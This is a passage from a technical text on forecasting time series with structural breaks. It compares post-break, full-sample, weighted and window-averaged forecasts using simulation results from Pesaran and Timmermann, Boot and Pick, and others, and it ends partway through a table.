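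For the smaller rise in persistence, from 0.6 to 0.9, the window with the lowest averaged error included between 10 and 20 pre-break observations. Fewer were best when the post-break period was longer or the break was larger. With 100 observations on each side of the break, the averaged error was about 1.02, compared with 1.006 without a break. Even a sizeable rise in persistence therefore increased the error only modestly when half of the sample came from the new regime.

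Pesaran and Timmermann suggest that post-break data so often fail to beat a full sample in practice partly because biases offset each other after a fall in persistence. This seems to conflict with Kruse's simulations, in which splitting the sample produced large gains after a fall and small gains, if any, after most rises. But Kruse corrected the coefficient for small-sample bias, so old data had little bias left to offset. Kruse also used longer post-break periods, of 45 to 105 observations, and forecast up to 25 periods ahead, while Pesaran and Timmermann looked only one step ahead. When the coefficient fell from 1 to 0.7 in Kruse's simulations, the gain from splitting grew over the first five horizons and then levelled off.

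Their table of biases also shows that the offset works only when few pre-break observations are included. When persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and there are 100 post-break observations, adding a handful of pre-break observations nearly removes the bias, but adding 100 produces an error of +0.2 instead. Both studies are consistent with using a little pre-break data after a fall in persistence and avoiding a lot of it.

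### Small shifts in the mean

In two further experiments, Pesaran and Timmermann raised the mean from 1 to 2 or lowered it from 2 to 1, with $\phi = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 1$. The largest window gave the lowest error in every case. When the mean rose, adding 100 pre-break observations reduced the averaged root mean squared error from 1.152 to 1.017 with ten post-break observations, and from 1.012 to 1.007 with 100 post-break observations. They conclude that using all the data is difficult to improve on, at least for breaks of similar size.

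That condition matters because the shift was small. The series has a standard deviation of 2.3, so a change of 1 in its mean is only 0.44 standard deviations. At the new mean, it changes the one-step forecast by just $(1-\phi)\delta = 0.1$. Even with 100 observations on each side of the break, $\zeta$ is then about

$$\frac{0.1^2}{1/100 + 1/100} = 0.5 .$$

The full sample is therefore also the better choice under the break-even rule. With the same sample, the break-even shift is about 1.4, or 0.6 standard deviations of the series, and a shift of three standard deviations gives a $\zeta$ of about 24. The experiments show that forecasters can ignore small mean shifts in a persistent series, but they are not evidence about the large level shifts that cause forecast failure.

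Forecast error does not always fall steadily as the estimation window grows. In *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, Nocciola (2019) simulated pairs of series that share a long-run relationship, with a break at a known date. In one experiment, the constant in this relationship rose from 2 to 3.5 and the coefficient linking the series fell from 0.5 to 0.1. With ten post-break observations, the combined error of the two forecasts was highest when the window also included five pre-break observations. The error fell below that of using only post-break data once the window included 20 pre-break observations, and it was lowest with all 100. With 100 post-break observations, the error was lowest with three pre-break observations and highest with 30.

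Adding only a few old observations was the safest way to use old data in the constant-mean example, but it was the worst choice in this system when the post-break period was short. A forecaster who adds a little old data as a compromise may therefore do worse than one who uses only post-break data or the full sample. Nocciola used 1,000 repetitions per setting and conditioned on one fixed latest value, so the exact turning points may not carry over to other forecast origins.

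### Changes in variance and prediction intervals

When only the variance rises at a break, pre-break data add no bias and are less noisy than post-break data, so they are especially useful for estimating the mean and the coefficients. Pesaran and Timmermann raised the innovation standard deviation in their AR(1) from 0.5 to 2, with ten observations after the break. Adding 100 pre-break observations reduced the averaged root mean squared error from 2.263 to 2.043, close to the lowest attainable value of 2.

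When the standard deviation fell from 2 to 0.5, the results depended on how much data there was on each side of the break.

| Post-break observations | No old data | 2 old | 10 old | 100 old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.797 | 0.739 | 0.552 |
| 20 | 0.567 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.543 |
| 50 | 0.515 | 0.535 | 0.549 | 0.527 |

A few noisy observations can dominate the least-squares fit in a short window and make it worse. But a long stretch of noisy data still helps estimate $\phi$, because larger innovations also produce larger movements in the lagged values the model predicts from. Adding 100 old observations therefore reduced the error when there were only 10 or 20 post-break observations, but with 50, the post-break data were enough and the old data only added noise.

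Prediction intervals need different treatment because their width depends on the current innovation variance. For a regression in which only the variance has risen, Pesaran and Timmermann recommend using all the data to estimate the coefficients but only the post-break variance to describe the forecast error. Suppose a series has a constant mean, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1 for 60 observations and 2 for the next 40. The average of the last 40 values has an estimation variance of 0.10, compared with 0.022 for the average of all 100, so the full sample gives the better point forecast.

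The variance of all 100 observations, however, is a mixture of the two regimes:

$$\frac{60 \times 1 + 40 \times 4}{100} = 2.2 .$$

A 95 percent interval based on this figure extends 2.9 on either side of the forecast instead of 3.9, so it contains the outcome only about 85 percent of the time. The forecaster can avoid this by keeping the full-sample mean and calculating the variance from the last 40 residuals. With so few residuals, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 11 percent, so the interval's width is still uncertain.

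If the standard deviation instead falls from 2 to 1, the mixed variance is 2.8 and the nominal 95 percent interval contains the outcome about 99.9 percent of the time. The point forecasts hardly differ in accuracy, with estimation variances of 0.028 for the full sample and 0.025 for the post-break data, so using only recent data mainly makes the interval more accurate.

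## What misplaced, missed and false breaks cost

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the break date, and may place the break too early or too late, miss it, or detect one that never happened. How much each error reduces forecast accuracy depends mainly on the size of the break and on how many observations follow the estimated date.

### One error at a time

The table compares how much each window adds to the innovation variance of 1 for the series of 100 observations with a shift of $\delta$ after observation 60.

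| Window | No shift | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=1$ | $\delta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split after 60 (correct date) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Split after 50 (10 too early) | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Split after 70 (10 too late) | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| No split | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.370 | 1.450 |

In the "No shift" column every split is a false break. In the others, "No split" is a missed break.

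A date that is $k$ observations too late leaves $40-k$ observations, all from the new regime, so it adds $1/(40-k)$ whatever the size of the shift. A date that is $k$ too early brings $k$ old observations into the window and adds

$$\left(\frac{k}{40+k}\right)^2\delta^2 + \frac{1}{40+k} .$$

With $k = 10$, the early date gives a lower prediction error than the late one if the shift is below 0.58, and a higher error if the shift is above it. If the shift is below 0.35, the early date also gives a lower error than the correct one, because the ten extra observations reduce the estimation variance by more than they increase the squared bias.

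Large dating errors are rare when the shift is large. At $\delta = 2$, about 95 percent of estimated dates fall within three observations of the true one, and a date three observations too early adds only 0.043 to the prediction error. Late dates raise the error substantially when they leave very little data. A date 35 observations too late leaves five observations and adds 0.2.

For a model with a fixed mean and no other way to adapt, missing a break of one standard deviation adds 0.37, far more than misplacing it by ten observations. The shift gives a global AR(1) fitted to the same series a coefficient of about 0.19, which lowers the addition to about 0.27, ignoring estimation variance. Exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives the old mean almost no weight 40 observations after the break and adds only 0.05.

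### False breaks found by searching

The table lists a loss of 0.025 for a false break after observation 60, compared with 0.010 for no split. The 0.025 figure assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. A search instead picks the date at which noise makes the two segment averages differ most, and the forecast then uses a misleading average.

Let $W$ be the squared difference between the two segment averages, divided by its variance. When the mean is constant, this difference is independent of the error in the full-sample average, so a split after a share $\tau$ of the $T$ observations adds

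$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1 + W\,\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

to the innovation variance. For a date fixed in advance, $W$ averages 1. The standard test for one break at an unknown date, which Donald Andrews published in 1993, reports a break at the 5 percent level only if $W$ exceeds 8.85. Any false break it reports therefore comes with a large $W$.

| Date of the false break | Addition if fixed in advance | Minimum addition if the test reports it |
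|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 60 | 0.025 | 0.14 |
| 85 | 0.067 | 0.51 |
| 95 | 0.20 | 1.69 |

The test normally excludes the last 15 percent of the sample, so the final row applies to a wider search, which has an even higher critical value. A false break near the forecast origin can more than double the MSFE, while one early in the series barely raises it. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference after estimation of breaks*, warn more generally that ignoring the randomness of the estimated break date can severely bias estimates.

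Altansukh and Osborn (2021) confirm through simulations in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series* that false breaks increase forecast error. They generated 5,000 samples of 100 observations in which a series depended on its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.9, and on the previous value of a second series. Nothing changed during the sample, but a break test designed to allow for changes in variance, with a nominal level of 5 percent, detected a break in 18.1 percent of the samples. Using only the data after each detected break raised the MSFE by 12.4 percent.

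In the remaining samples the two forecasts were identical, so the whole increase came from the false breaks. A false break therefore raised the expected squared error by about $0.124/0.181$, or 69 percent of the usual MSFE. The loss was this large partly because the model's three coefficients could be estimated from a last segment as short as ten observations. A two-step procedure, which estimates any change in variance first and reweights the data before testing the coefficients, reduced false breaks to 8.3 percent of samples and the increase in MSFE to 5.4 percent.

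Long memory is another source of false breaks. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) considers a search that chooses the number of mean shifts by BIC. In a long-memory series without breaks, the improvement in fit from the best split grows as a power of the sample length, but the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so the search will find a false break if the series is long enough. Setting the minimum segment length as a fixed number of observations makes this more likely because it allows more break dates. False breaks may harm forecasts less than in an independent series, since the recent average of a long-memory series helps predict its near future.

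### Breaks that nobody can date

When a break is large enough to matter but not so large that it is obvious, a test often detects it, but the data give little information about when it happened. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, studied how well the standard 95 percent intervals for a break date work for breaks of this size. The table restates their large-sample results for a break in the middle of the sample in terms of a mean shift in a series of 100 observations.

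| Shift, in standard deviations | Test detects a break | Interval contains the true date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 86% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 93% |
| 1.6 | 100% | 94% |

At a shift of 0.8 the analyst is almost certain to find a break, yet the interval misses its date about one time in seven instead of one in twenty. The standard interval assumes a break so large, relative to the sampling error, that its existence is beyond doubt. Elliott and Müller instead assume that the break shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the sample size $T$ grows, which keeps the standardized break size and the probability of detection constant. If even the best test cannot detect a break with certainty, no method can locate it reliably, and the date error remains a sizeable fraction of the sample however long the series is.

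A statistically small break may still matter a great deal to an economist. Quarterly growth of US output has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. With 180 quarters of data, the row for 1.2 in the table corresponds to a shift of 0.89 points per quarter, so the standard interval becomes fairly accurate only when annual growth changes by more than 3.5 points. A rise of 0.25 points per quarter would be a major economic event, but it is very hard to detect, and harder still to date.

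Confidence sets that include every break date a suitable test does not reject avoid most of this false precision. In Altansukh and Osborn's simulations without a break, one such set contained on average 65 of the roughly 80 admissible dates, which correctly indicated that no break could be dated from the data.

An uncertain break date also makes the post-break estimates less reliable than their standard errors indicate. In *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, Elliott and Müller (2008) examine tests about the mean after the break. An estimated date that is too early includes data from the old regime and makes the test invalid, while one that is too late only discards usable data. When the estimated date is treated as the true one, tests with a nominal level of 5 percent reject the correct mean up to about 29 percent of the time. Testing for a break first, and splitting the sample only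 if the test is significant, makes the over-rejection worse. Keeping the rejection rate at or below 5 percent for every break size would require raising the critical value from 1.96 to about 4.9.

A break date that is estimated too early does less harm in forecasting, because lower variance can offset some bias in the squared error. Prediction intervals are also less affected than confidence intervals for the mean. With 40 post-break observations, the standard error of the mean is 0.16 and the standard deviation of the next innovation is 1, so most of the prediction interval's width comes from the innovation.

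### How large a break must be when its date is uncertain

If the break date is known, splitting the sample there lowers the MSFE when the standardized break size exceeds 1. Boot and Pick derive the corresponding threshold for an estimated date. They again let the break shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ so that the date stays uncertain in large samples.

For a shift in the mean, let $\tau$ be the share of the sample before the break, $\hat\tau$ its estimate and $\kappa = \sqrt{T}\,\delta/\sigma$. In large samples the difference between the two forecasts is

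$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\left(\text{MSFE}_{\text{post}} - \text{MSFE}_{\text{full}}\right) = E\left[\left(u(\hat\tau) - \kappa\,\frac{\max(\tau-\hat\tau,\,0)}{1-\hat\tau}\right)^2\right] - \kappa^2\tau^2 - 1 .$$

Here $u(\hat\tau)$ is the average innovation after the estimated date, multiplied by $\sqrt T/\sigma$. The fraction is the bias from a date that is too early, which is zero if the date is correct or too late. The last two terms are the squared bias and the estimation variance of the full-sample forecast. If the date were fixed at observation 50 in the example with $\delta = 1$, the right side would be $2 + 4 - 36 - 1 = -31$. Dividing by 100 gives −0.31, which is 0.06 minus 0.37 in the first table.

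When the break date is estimated, $\hat\tau$ is random and depends on the same innovations as $u(\hat\tau)$, so the expectation has no simple formula. Boot and Pick evaluated it by simulation, with 50,000 repetitions for each combination of break date and size. The difference is positive when there is no break and falls steadily as the break grows, so the forecasts are equally accurate at only one break size. The shifts in the table are their thresholds converted to a series of 100 observations with variance 1.

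| Share of sample before the break | Standardized break size at the tie | Shift at the tie, date known | Shift at the tie, date estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.99 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 2.41 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.95 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 1.75 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 85% | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

In the running example, not knowing the break date raises the break-even shift from about 0.20 to about 0.36. At a shift of 0.36, the full-sample forecast adds 0.056 to the innovation variance. The two forecasts are equally accurate at that shift, so splitting at the estimated date also adds 0.056 on average, more than twice the 0.025 that splitting at the correct date would add.

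The threshold falls as the break comes later, partly because old observations are more useful when the new regime is short. Suppose the mean shifts by 0.33 after observation 85. Estimating the new mean from the correct window of 15 observations adds 0.067 to the expected squared forecast error, while dating the break ten observations too early adds only 0.057. When the break comes early, there is already plenty of new data, so including old data by mistake helps little.

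The other reason is that the search excludes dates near both ends of the sample, normally the first and last 15 percent. If the true break lies at the 15 percent mark, the estimated date can only be correct or too late, and a late date discards useful data. An estimate of a break at the 85 percent mark can only be correct or too early, and an early date lengthens the short window of data after the break. The potential gain from splitting also differs between the two cases. For a shift of 0.33 after observation 15, splitting at the correct date lowers the MSFE by only 0.0007 compared with not splitting, while splitting ten observations too late raises it by 0.0009.

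*Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, a short summary of this work for general readers, concludes that only a very large break is worth modelling. "Large" here means large relative to the standard error of the estimated change. A threshold of three standard errors is less than one standard deviation of the series' noise with 100 observations, and about a quarter of one with 1,000. Level shifts of several standard deviations are far above this threshold.

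Altansukh and Osborn use simulations to estimate the losses in finite samples. The table shows the MSFE of a forecast that splits the sample if a test finds a break, divided by the MSFE of the full-sample forecast. Only the model's constant changes, by 0.8 or 2 innovation standard deviations.

| Position of the break | Change of 0.8 | Change of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.041 | 0.790 |
| 50% | 1.008 | 0.673 |
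| 75% | 1.057 | 0.578 |

The larger change justified splitting wherever it occurred, especially when it came late, but the smaller change did not. When the smaller change came halfway through, the test missed 38 percent of the breaks, and the standard interval contained the true date in only 65 percent of the samples in which the test found a break.

Two other experiments separate the error caused by not knowing whether and when a break occurred from the error caused by a short window. In both, the innovation standard deviation rose from 1 to 4 when the coefficients changed. With known dates, post-break forecasts had an MSFE ratio of 0.980 when both slope coefficients changed and 1.016 when only the constant did. When the forecaster had to detect and date the break with the variance-tolerant test, the ratios rose to 1.130 and 1.200. This was partly because the higher noise made the change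 in coefficients harder to detect, and the test found it in only about 58 percent of the samples.

### Testing whether a break is worth modelling

Boot and Pick also extend their known-date test to a break whose date is estimated. For every admissible date, the analyst computes the squared change in the forecast divided by its variance, and keeps the largest value. The critical value depends on the date that gives this maximum. At the 5 percent level, it is 23.71 if the estimated break comes 15 percent into the sample, 15.38 at 60 percent and 11.37 at 85 percent. Andrews's test uses 8.85 at every date.

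Boot and Pick's critical values are higher than Andrews's because their null hypothesis allows a real break of up to 1.75 standard errors at the 60 percent mark, so the statistic must exceed what that break and noise can produce together. Andrews's null hypothesis is that nothing changed, so the statistic must exceed only what noise can produce. In the running example, an estimated shift at observation 60 must exceed 0.80 to be significant in Boot and Pick's test and 0.61 in Andrews's. With a known break date, the thresholds were 0.54 and 0.40.

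The critical value is looked up at the estimated break date, which may be wrong. Boot and Pick prove that this works as the significance level approaches zero, because the estimated date is then almost certainly close to the true one whenever the statistic is high enough to reject. The proof doesn't guarantee accuracy at the usual 5 percent level, but their large-sample simulations give actual rejection rates between 3 and 7 percent.

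A forecaster who splits the series only when the test is significant will often keep the global model when splitting would have been better, particularly if the series is persistent. With 120 independent observations and a break two standard errors above the threshold, the test was significant in 43 to 53 percent of samples, depending on the break's position. For an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.9, the rate was 9 percent for a break 15 percent of the way through the series and 44 percent for one 85 percent of the way through.

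### Extra costs for ARIMA models

Most of these calculations estimate only a mean, but an ARIMA model usually has more coefficients. For an ARMA(1,1) with a constant and an innovation variance of 1, estimating the coefficients adds about 0.03 to the MSFE with 100 observations and 0.15 with 20.

A full split re-estimates all coefficients even if only one has changed. In a regression with $k$ coefficients and predictors that average zero, a shift in the constant must be about $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as in a constant-only model before splitting reduces prediction error, averaged over forecast origins. When the break is known to fall after observation 60 of 100, the break-even shift rises from 0.20 with one coefficient to 0.35 with three and 0.46 with five.

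Choosing the orders separately for each segment adds another source of error. If the true model is an AR(2) whose second coefficient is 0.3, then by a large-sample approximation the AICc wrongly selects an AR(1) about 5 percent of the time with 100 observations and about two-thirds of the time with 20. Leaving out the second lag raises the MSFE by about 10 percent, while estimating its coefficient from 20 observations would raise it by about 5 percent. Selecting small models in short segments is sensible on average, but it can leave out dynamics that the full sample would have revealed. Similarly, a KPSS test used to choose $d$ has little power on a short segment, so it may well treat a random walk as stationary.

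Moving average terms are especially hard to estimate if they nearly cancel the autoregressive part. In an ARMA(1,1) with $\phi = 0.8$ and $\theta = -0.5$, the large-sample standard error of $\hat\theta$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\theta^2}{n}}\;\frac{1+\phi\theta}{|\phi+\theta|} ,$$

which is 0.17 with 100 observations and 0.39 with 20. With 20 observations the estimate could easily be anywhere from −1 to 0.2. This looks worse than it is for forecasting, because the errors in $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\theta$ tend to offset each other, and very different pairs of values give similar forecasts.

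A more serious problem arises when the estimate of $\theta$ is at the boundary of −1, which can happen in short samples even if the true value is well inside it. In an ARIMA(0,1,1), $\theta = -1$ makes the smoothing weight zero, so new observations no longer change the fitted model's level. The model then loses the adaptability that made differencing attractive.

A very short last segment may have too few observations to fit the model. With ten observations, the AICc penalty is 40 for an ARMA(2,2) with a constant and 5.7 for a constant mean, so the constant mean will almost always have the lower AICc. With fewer than eight observations, the AICc cannot be used for the ARMA(2,2). Seasonal models need still more data. A 12-month difference uses up the first 12 observations of a segment, leaving eight of 20, unless the analyst subtracts values from before the break, which carries the old level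 into the new segment.

### Breaks just before the forecast origin

A search cannot date the most recent breaks because each segment must have a minimum length. With 100 observations and a 15 percent minimum, the last break date the search can choose is observation 85. A later shift can affect the test only by changing the average of the last 15 values.

The table shows the smallest shift that would bring the test statistic at observation 85 up to Andrews's critical value if there were no noise. It also shows how much a shift of one standard deviation adds to the MSFE if the forecaster ignores it and if the forecaster splits the sample at observation 85.

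| Observations since the break | Shift needed to reach the critical value | Addition without a split, $\delta=1$ | Addition with a split after 85, $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

A shift of one standard deviation usually goes undetected until about 13 new observations have arrived. During that time, a forecast from the full-sample mean has an MSFE of more than 1.7, compared with 1.1 for a forecast made with ten new observations and knowledge of the shift's date. If the shift is large enough to be detected earlier, splitting at observation 85 gives the wrong date but still removes much of the bias.

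Shortening the minimum segment lets the search find later breaks but makes it less reliable at other dates. In the *Online appendix* to their paper, Boot and Pick (2019) repeated their calculations excluding only the first and last 5 percent of dates. For a break at the 60 percent mark, the standardized break size at which the forecasts are equally accurate rose from 1.75 to 2.32, which corresponds to a shift of 0.47 instead of 0.36 in the running example. The 5 percent critical value rose from 15.38 to 19.47. Searching more dates creates more chances for noise to look like a break, and some of those false breaks leave only a few observations for the forecast.

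If a forecaster suspects a very recent shift, differencing, exponential smoothing or intercept correction is a more practical first response than splitting the series, because none of them needs a break date.

### When there is more than one break

Boot and Pick's thresholds are for a single break and may mislead if there are several. Suppose the mean is 10 for 40 observations, 12 for the next 20 and 10 for the last 40, with a noise variance of 1. Ignoring noise, a one-break search finds equally strong evidence for a break after observation 40 and after observation 60. The standardized break size is about 3.3 at either date, well above the thresholds of 2.17 and 1.75, so under the theory the sample should be split.

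If the detected break is at observation 60, the forecast's mean squared error exceeds the innovation variance by 0.025. If it is at observation 40, the estimation window includes the 20 observations with a mean of 12, and the excess is 0.46. The average of the two is 0.24, compared with 0.17 for the full sample. Splitting at the one detected break is therefore worse on average than ignoring both breaks, although splitting at the true last break would be much better than either.

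A search that allows several breaks would probably avoid this error, because the remaining shift of two standard deviations is easy to detect once the analyst splits at either date. The example is more an argument against stopping after one break than against splitting. Boot and Pick estimated their models on moving windows of 120 months to make several breaks in one window less likely.

One could also apply their theory to only the last two segments, treating the break before them as the start of the sample. But that starting date is also an estimate, and the thresholds do not account for errors in it or for the additional searching. An uncertain date should still raise the break-even size when there are several breaks, but the exact thresholds may not carry over.

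## Methods between a full split and a single fit

A full split uses the old data only to date the break, while a global model treats old and new data alike. The methods in between keep some of the information in the old data. They differ in their assumptions about what changed and how much the forecaster knows about the change.

### Step and slope terms with shared dynamics

If a break changed only the level or the slope of a series, one ARIMA model can still cover the whole history. The forecaster adds a step term, and if necessary a slope term, at each break date:

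$$y_t = \mu + \beta t + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\delta_j S_{j,t} + \eta_j\,(t-T_j)\,S_{j,t}\right] + x_t .$$

Here $S_{j,t}$ is 0 up to the break date $T_j$ and 1 afterwards, and $x_t$ is an ARMA process with the same coefficients and variance throughout. Statisticians call the added terms intervention terms. Maximum likelihood estimates all the coefficients together, and each $S_{j,t}$ stays at 1 in the forecast.

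The advantage is that only the level and slope have to be estimated from the short last segment. For example, suppose an ARMA(1,1) with a constant and innovation variance 1 has 80 observations before a level shift and 20 after it. A full split estimates three coefficients from the last 20 observations, which adds about $3/20 = 0.15$ to the MSFE. A model with a step term still estimates the new level from those 20 observations but uses all 100 for the other two coefficients, which adds about $1/20 + 2/100 = 0.07$.

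The theory of Boot and Pick covers such models because it allows some parameters to stay constant across the break. Those parameters do not affect the comparison between modelling the break and ignoring it, so $\zeta$ depends only on the parameters that change. With a known break after observation 60 of 100, a step term therefore starts to reduce prediction error at a shift of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for a full split of three coefficients.

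Sharing dynamics across regimes increases forecast error if persistence also changed. Suppose that in an AR(1) with the same 80 and 20 observations, $\phi$ fell from 0.9 to 0.5 when the level shifted. The shared estimate would be about 0.88, because the persistent old regime dominates the fit. The error in $\phi$ alone would add about 0.19 to the MSFE, whereas a full split would add about 0.10.

Differencing turns a level shift into a single unusual change, so adding a step term to a random walk with drift only removes that change from the drift estimate. This can still be worthwhile because, in a series with 100 changes, a jump of ten standard deviations biases the estimated drift by 0.1 standard deviations per period, or 1.2 over a twelve-period forecast.

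### Optimal weights

Another approach keeps every observation but gives old ones less weight. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) proposes least squares with a separate weight for each segment. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives formulas for the weights that minimize the mean squared forecast error. For one shift in the mean, every observation within a regime gets the same weight, so the forecast is a weighted average of the full-sample and post-break forecasts, with only one weight to choose.

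Let $a$ be the weight on the full-sample forecast. Write $V$ for the estimation variance of that forecast, $B^2$ for its squared bias, and $D$ for the additional estimation variance of the post-break forecast. If the noise variance is constant, the noise in the difference between the two forecasts is uncorrelated with the noise in the full-sample forecast. The combination therefore adds

$$V + a^2B^2 + (1-a)^2D$$

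to the innovation variance. This is lowest when $aB^2 = (1-a)D$. Since $B^2/D$ equals $\zeta$, the square of the standardized break size, the best weight is

$$a^* = \frac{D}{D+B^2} = \frac{1}{1+\zeta} .$$

Boot and Pick obtain the same weight in large samples for a wider class of models, including autoregressions.

In the series of 100 observations with noise variance 1 and a shift of 0.5 after observation 60, $V = 0.01$, $D = 0.015$ and $B^2 = 0.09$, so $\zeta = 6$ and the full-sample forecast gets a weight of $1/7$. Each observation before the shift has a weight of about 0.0014, and each one after it has a weight of about 0.0229. The combination adds 0.0229 to the MSFE, compared with 0.025 for the post-break forecast and 0.10 for the full-sample forecast.

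The gain over the post-break forecast is $D/(1+\zeta)$, so it is largest when the last segment is short and the shift is small. Pesaran and colleagues calculate the MSFE for 100 observations, five of them after the break. For a shift of half a standard deviation, optimal weights reduce the MSFE to 90 percent of the full-sample figure, compared with 97 percent when using only post-break data. For a shift of two standard deviations, both methods reduce it to about 26 percent.

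If only the noise variance changes, each observation's weight is inversely proportional to its noise variance. When the standard deviation doubles at the break, each old observation gets four times the weight of a new one.

With two breaks, an older regime can get more weight per observation than the latest one. In an example from the same paper, the first 30 observations have a mean 0.5 below the current one, the next 30 have a mean 1.5 above it, and the last 40 come from the current regime. The optimal weights per observation are 0.0136, 0.0046 and 0.0113. The oldest observations get the most weight because their negative bias offsets the positive bias of the middle segment. These weights add 0.011 to the MSFE, less than half as much as the post-break forecast adds. The offset works only if the forecaster knows both shifts accurately.

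### Why estimated weights lose much of the gain

In practice the forecaster has to estimate $\zeta$. If the date and the noise variance are known and only the size of the shift is estimated, the addition in the example rises from 0.0229 to 0.0287, which makes the combination worse than the post-break forecast.

The estimated weight and the forecast depend on the same noise. When noise exaggerates the shift, the formula gives more weight to the post-break average, which is then too far from the old mean. When noise makes the shift look smaller, the formula moves the forecast even further towards the old mean. The estimated weight is still useful for a shift of only 0.2, where it adds 0.022 to the prediction error, compared with 0.024 for the full sample and 0.025 for the post-break data.

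Errors in the break's date matter more than errors in its size. If the forecaster knows the date but believes the shift is 1 when it is 0.5, the combination adds 0.024. If the forecaster knows the size but dates the break ten observations too early, it adds 0.034. Pesaran and colleagues find the same ranking in large samples, where the effect of an uncertain date on the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ and the effect of an uncertain size shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$.

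Searching for the break date also inflates the estimate of $\zeta$. Boot and Pick point out that this gives the post-break forecast too much weight. In their calculations, the combined forecast was less accurate than the full-sample forecast when the break was small, but more accurate than the post-break forecast over a wide range of break sizes and dates.

Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah developed a related method that combines full-sample and post-break estimates. In the University of Kansas's *New estimation method achieves optimal forecasts when market experiences structural breaks*, Parsaeian says that at worst it performs as well as the post-break estimate. No rule can guarantee this for a single shifting mean, because even when the break date is known, a rule that beats the post-break estimate at some shift sizes must do worse at others. Such a guarantee is possible only when several coefficients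 change together.

Pesaran and colleagues also propose robust weights, which need neither a date nor a size. They average the optimal weights over all possible break dates, treating each date as equally likely. In large samples the weight on observation $t$ is approximately proportional to

$$-\log(1 - t/T) \quad \text{for } t < T,$$

and the weight on the last observation is proportional to $\log T$. With 100 observations, the last one gets a weight of 0.045, the 50th gets 0.007 and the first gets 0.0001.

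### Choosing or averaging windows without a break date

Cross-validation chooses the estimation window by testing how well each candidate would have forecast the recent past. Pesaran and Timmermann reserve the last quarter of the sample for this test and require at least a tenth of the sample for estimation. With 100 observations, the procedure is:

1. Take a possible starting point between observations 1 and 65.
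2. Fit the model from that point to observation 75 and forecast observation 76. Extend the window by one observation and repeat until there are 25 forecasts.
3. Compute the average squared error for each starting point and choose the one with the lowest.
4. Refit the model from that point to observation 100 and forecast.

If a break test gives a date, the forecaster can limit the search to starting points no later than the first observation after the break.

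The method assumes that a window that worked well in the test period will keep working. The length of the test period is a compromise, because a long one favors windows that suited older conditions and a short one makes the ranking noisy. If the errors have variance 1, the average of 25 squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.28, although much of that noise is common to all candidates and does not affect their ranking.

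Cross-validation also reacts slowly to recent breaks. In the example, the shortest possible final window has 36 observations. If the break came after observation 75, even that window includes 11 observations from before the break, and most candidate windows include many more.

Averaging forecasts across windows avoids choosing a single window. The forecaster fits the same model from every admissible starting point and averages the forecasts, either equally or with weights inversely proportional to each window's MSFE in the test period. Every window contains the latest observations but only the longest contain the oldest, so an equal average gives older data gradually less weight. This protects against a break at an unknown date, but it never discards the old regime completely.

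The table shows how much each method adds to the MSFE in the constant-mean example with a break after observation 60. The equal average uses all 90 windows with at least 11 observations.

| Method | No shift | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=1$ | $\delta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.370 | 1.450 |
| Post-break data, date known | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
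| Optimal weights, date and size known | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Optimal weights, date known, size estimated | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Robust weights | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0.240 |
| Equal average over windows | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.292 |

For a shift of 0.2, the equal average forecasts better than either the full sample or the post-break data, although it uses no information about the break. For a shift of 2, it removes about 80 percent of the error that the full sample adds, but it still adds more than ten times as much error as the post-break forecast. A break that large is easy to date, so the forecaster would do better to use the date.

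### Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations

Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) tested these methods on simulated data. The series to be forecast, $y$, depended on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.9 and on the previous value of a second series, $x$, with a coefficient of 1, where $x$ was an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.9. Of the eight experiments, one had no break, five had changes in the coefficients and two had changes only in the noise. Each experiment had 5,000 runs, with samples of 100 or 200 observations and any break a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

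The table shows the MSFE relative to the full-sample forecast for 100 observations and a break after observation 50. "Dated" methods use a break date estimated with Bai and Perron's procedure, and "undated" methods do not use one.

| Change at the break | Post-break, dated | Cross-validation, dated | Cross-validation, undated | Equal average, undated | Inverse-MSFE average, dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
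| None | 1.017 | 1.006 | 1.032 | 1.030 | 1.001 |
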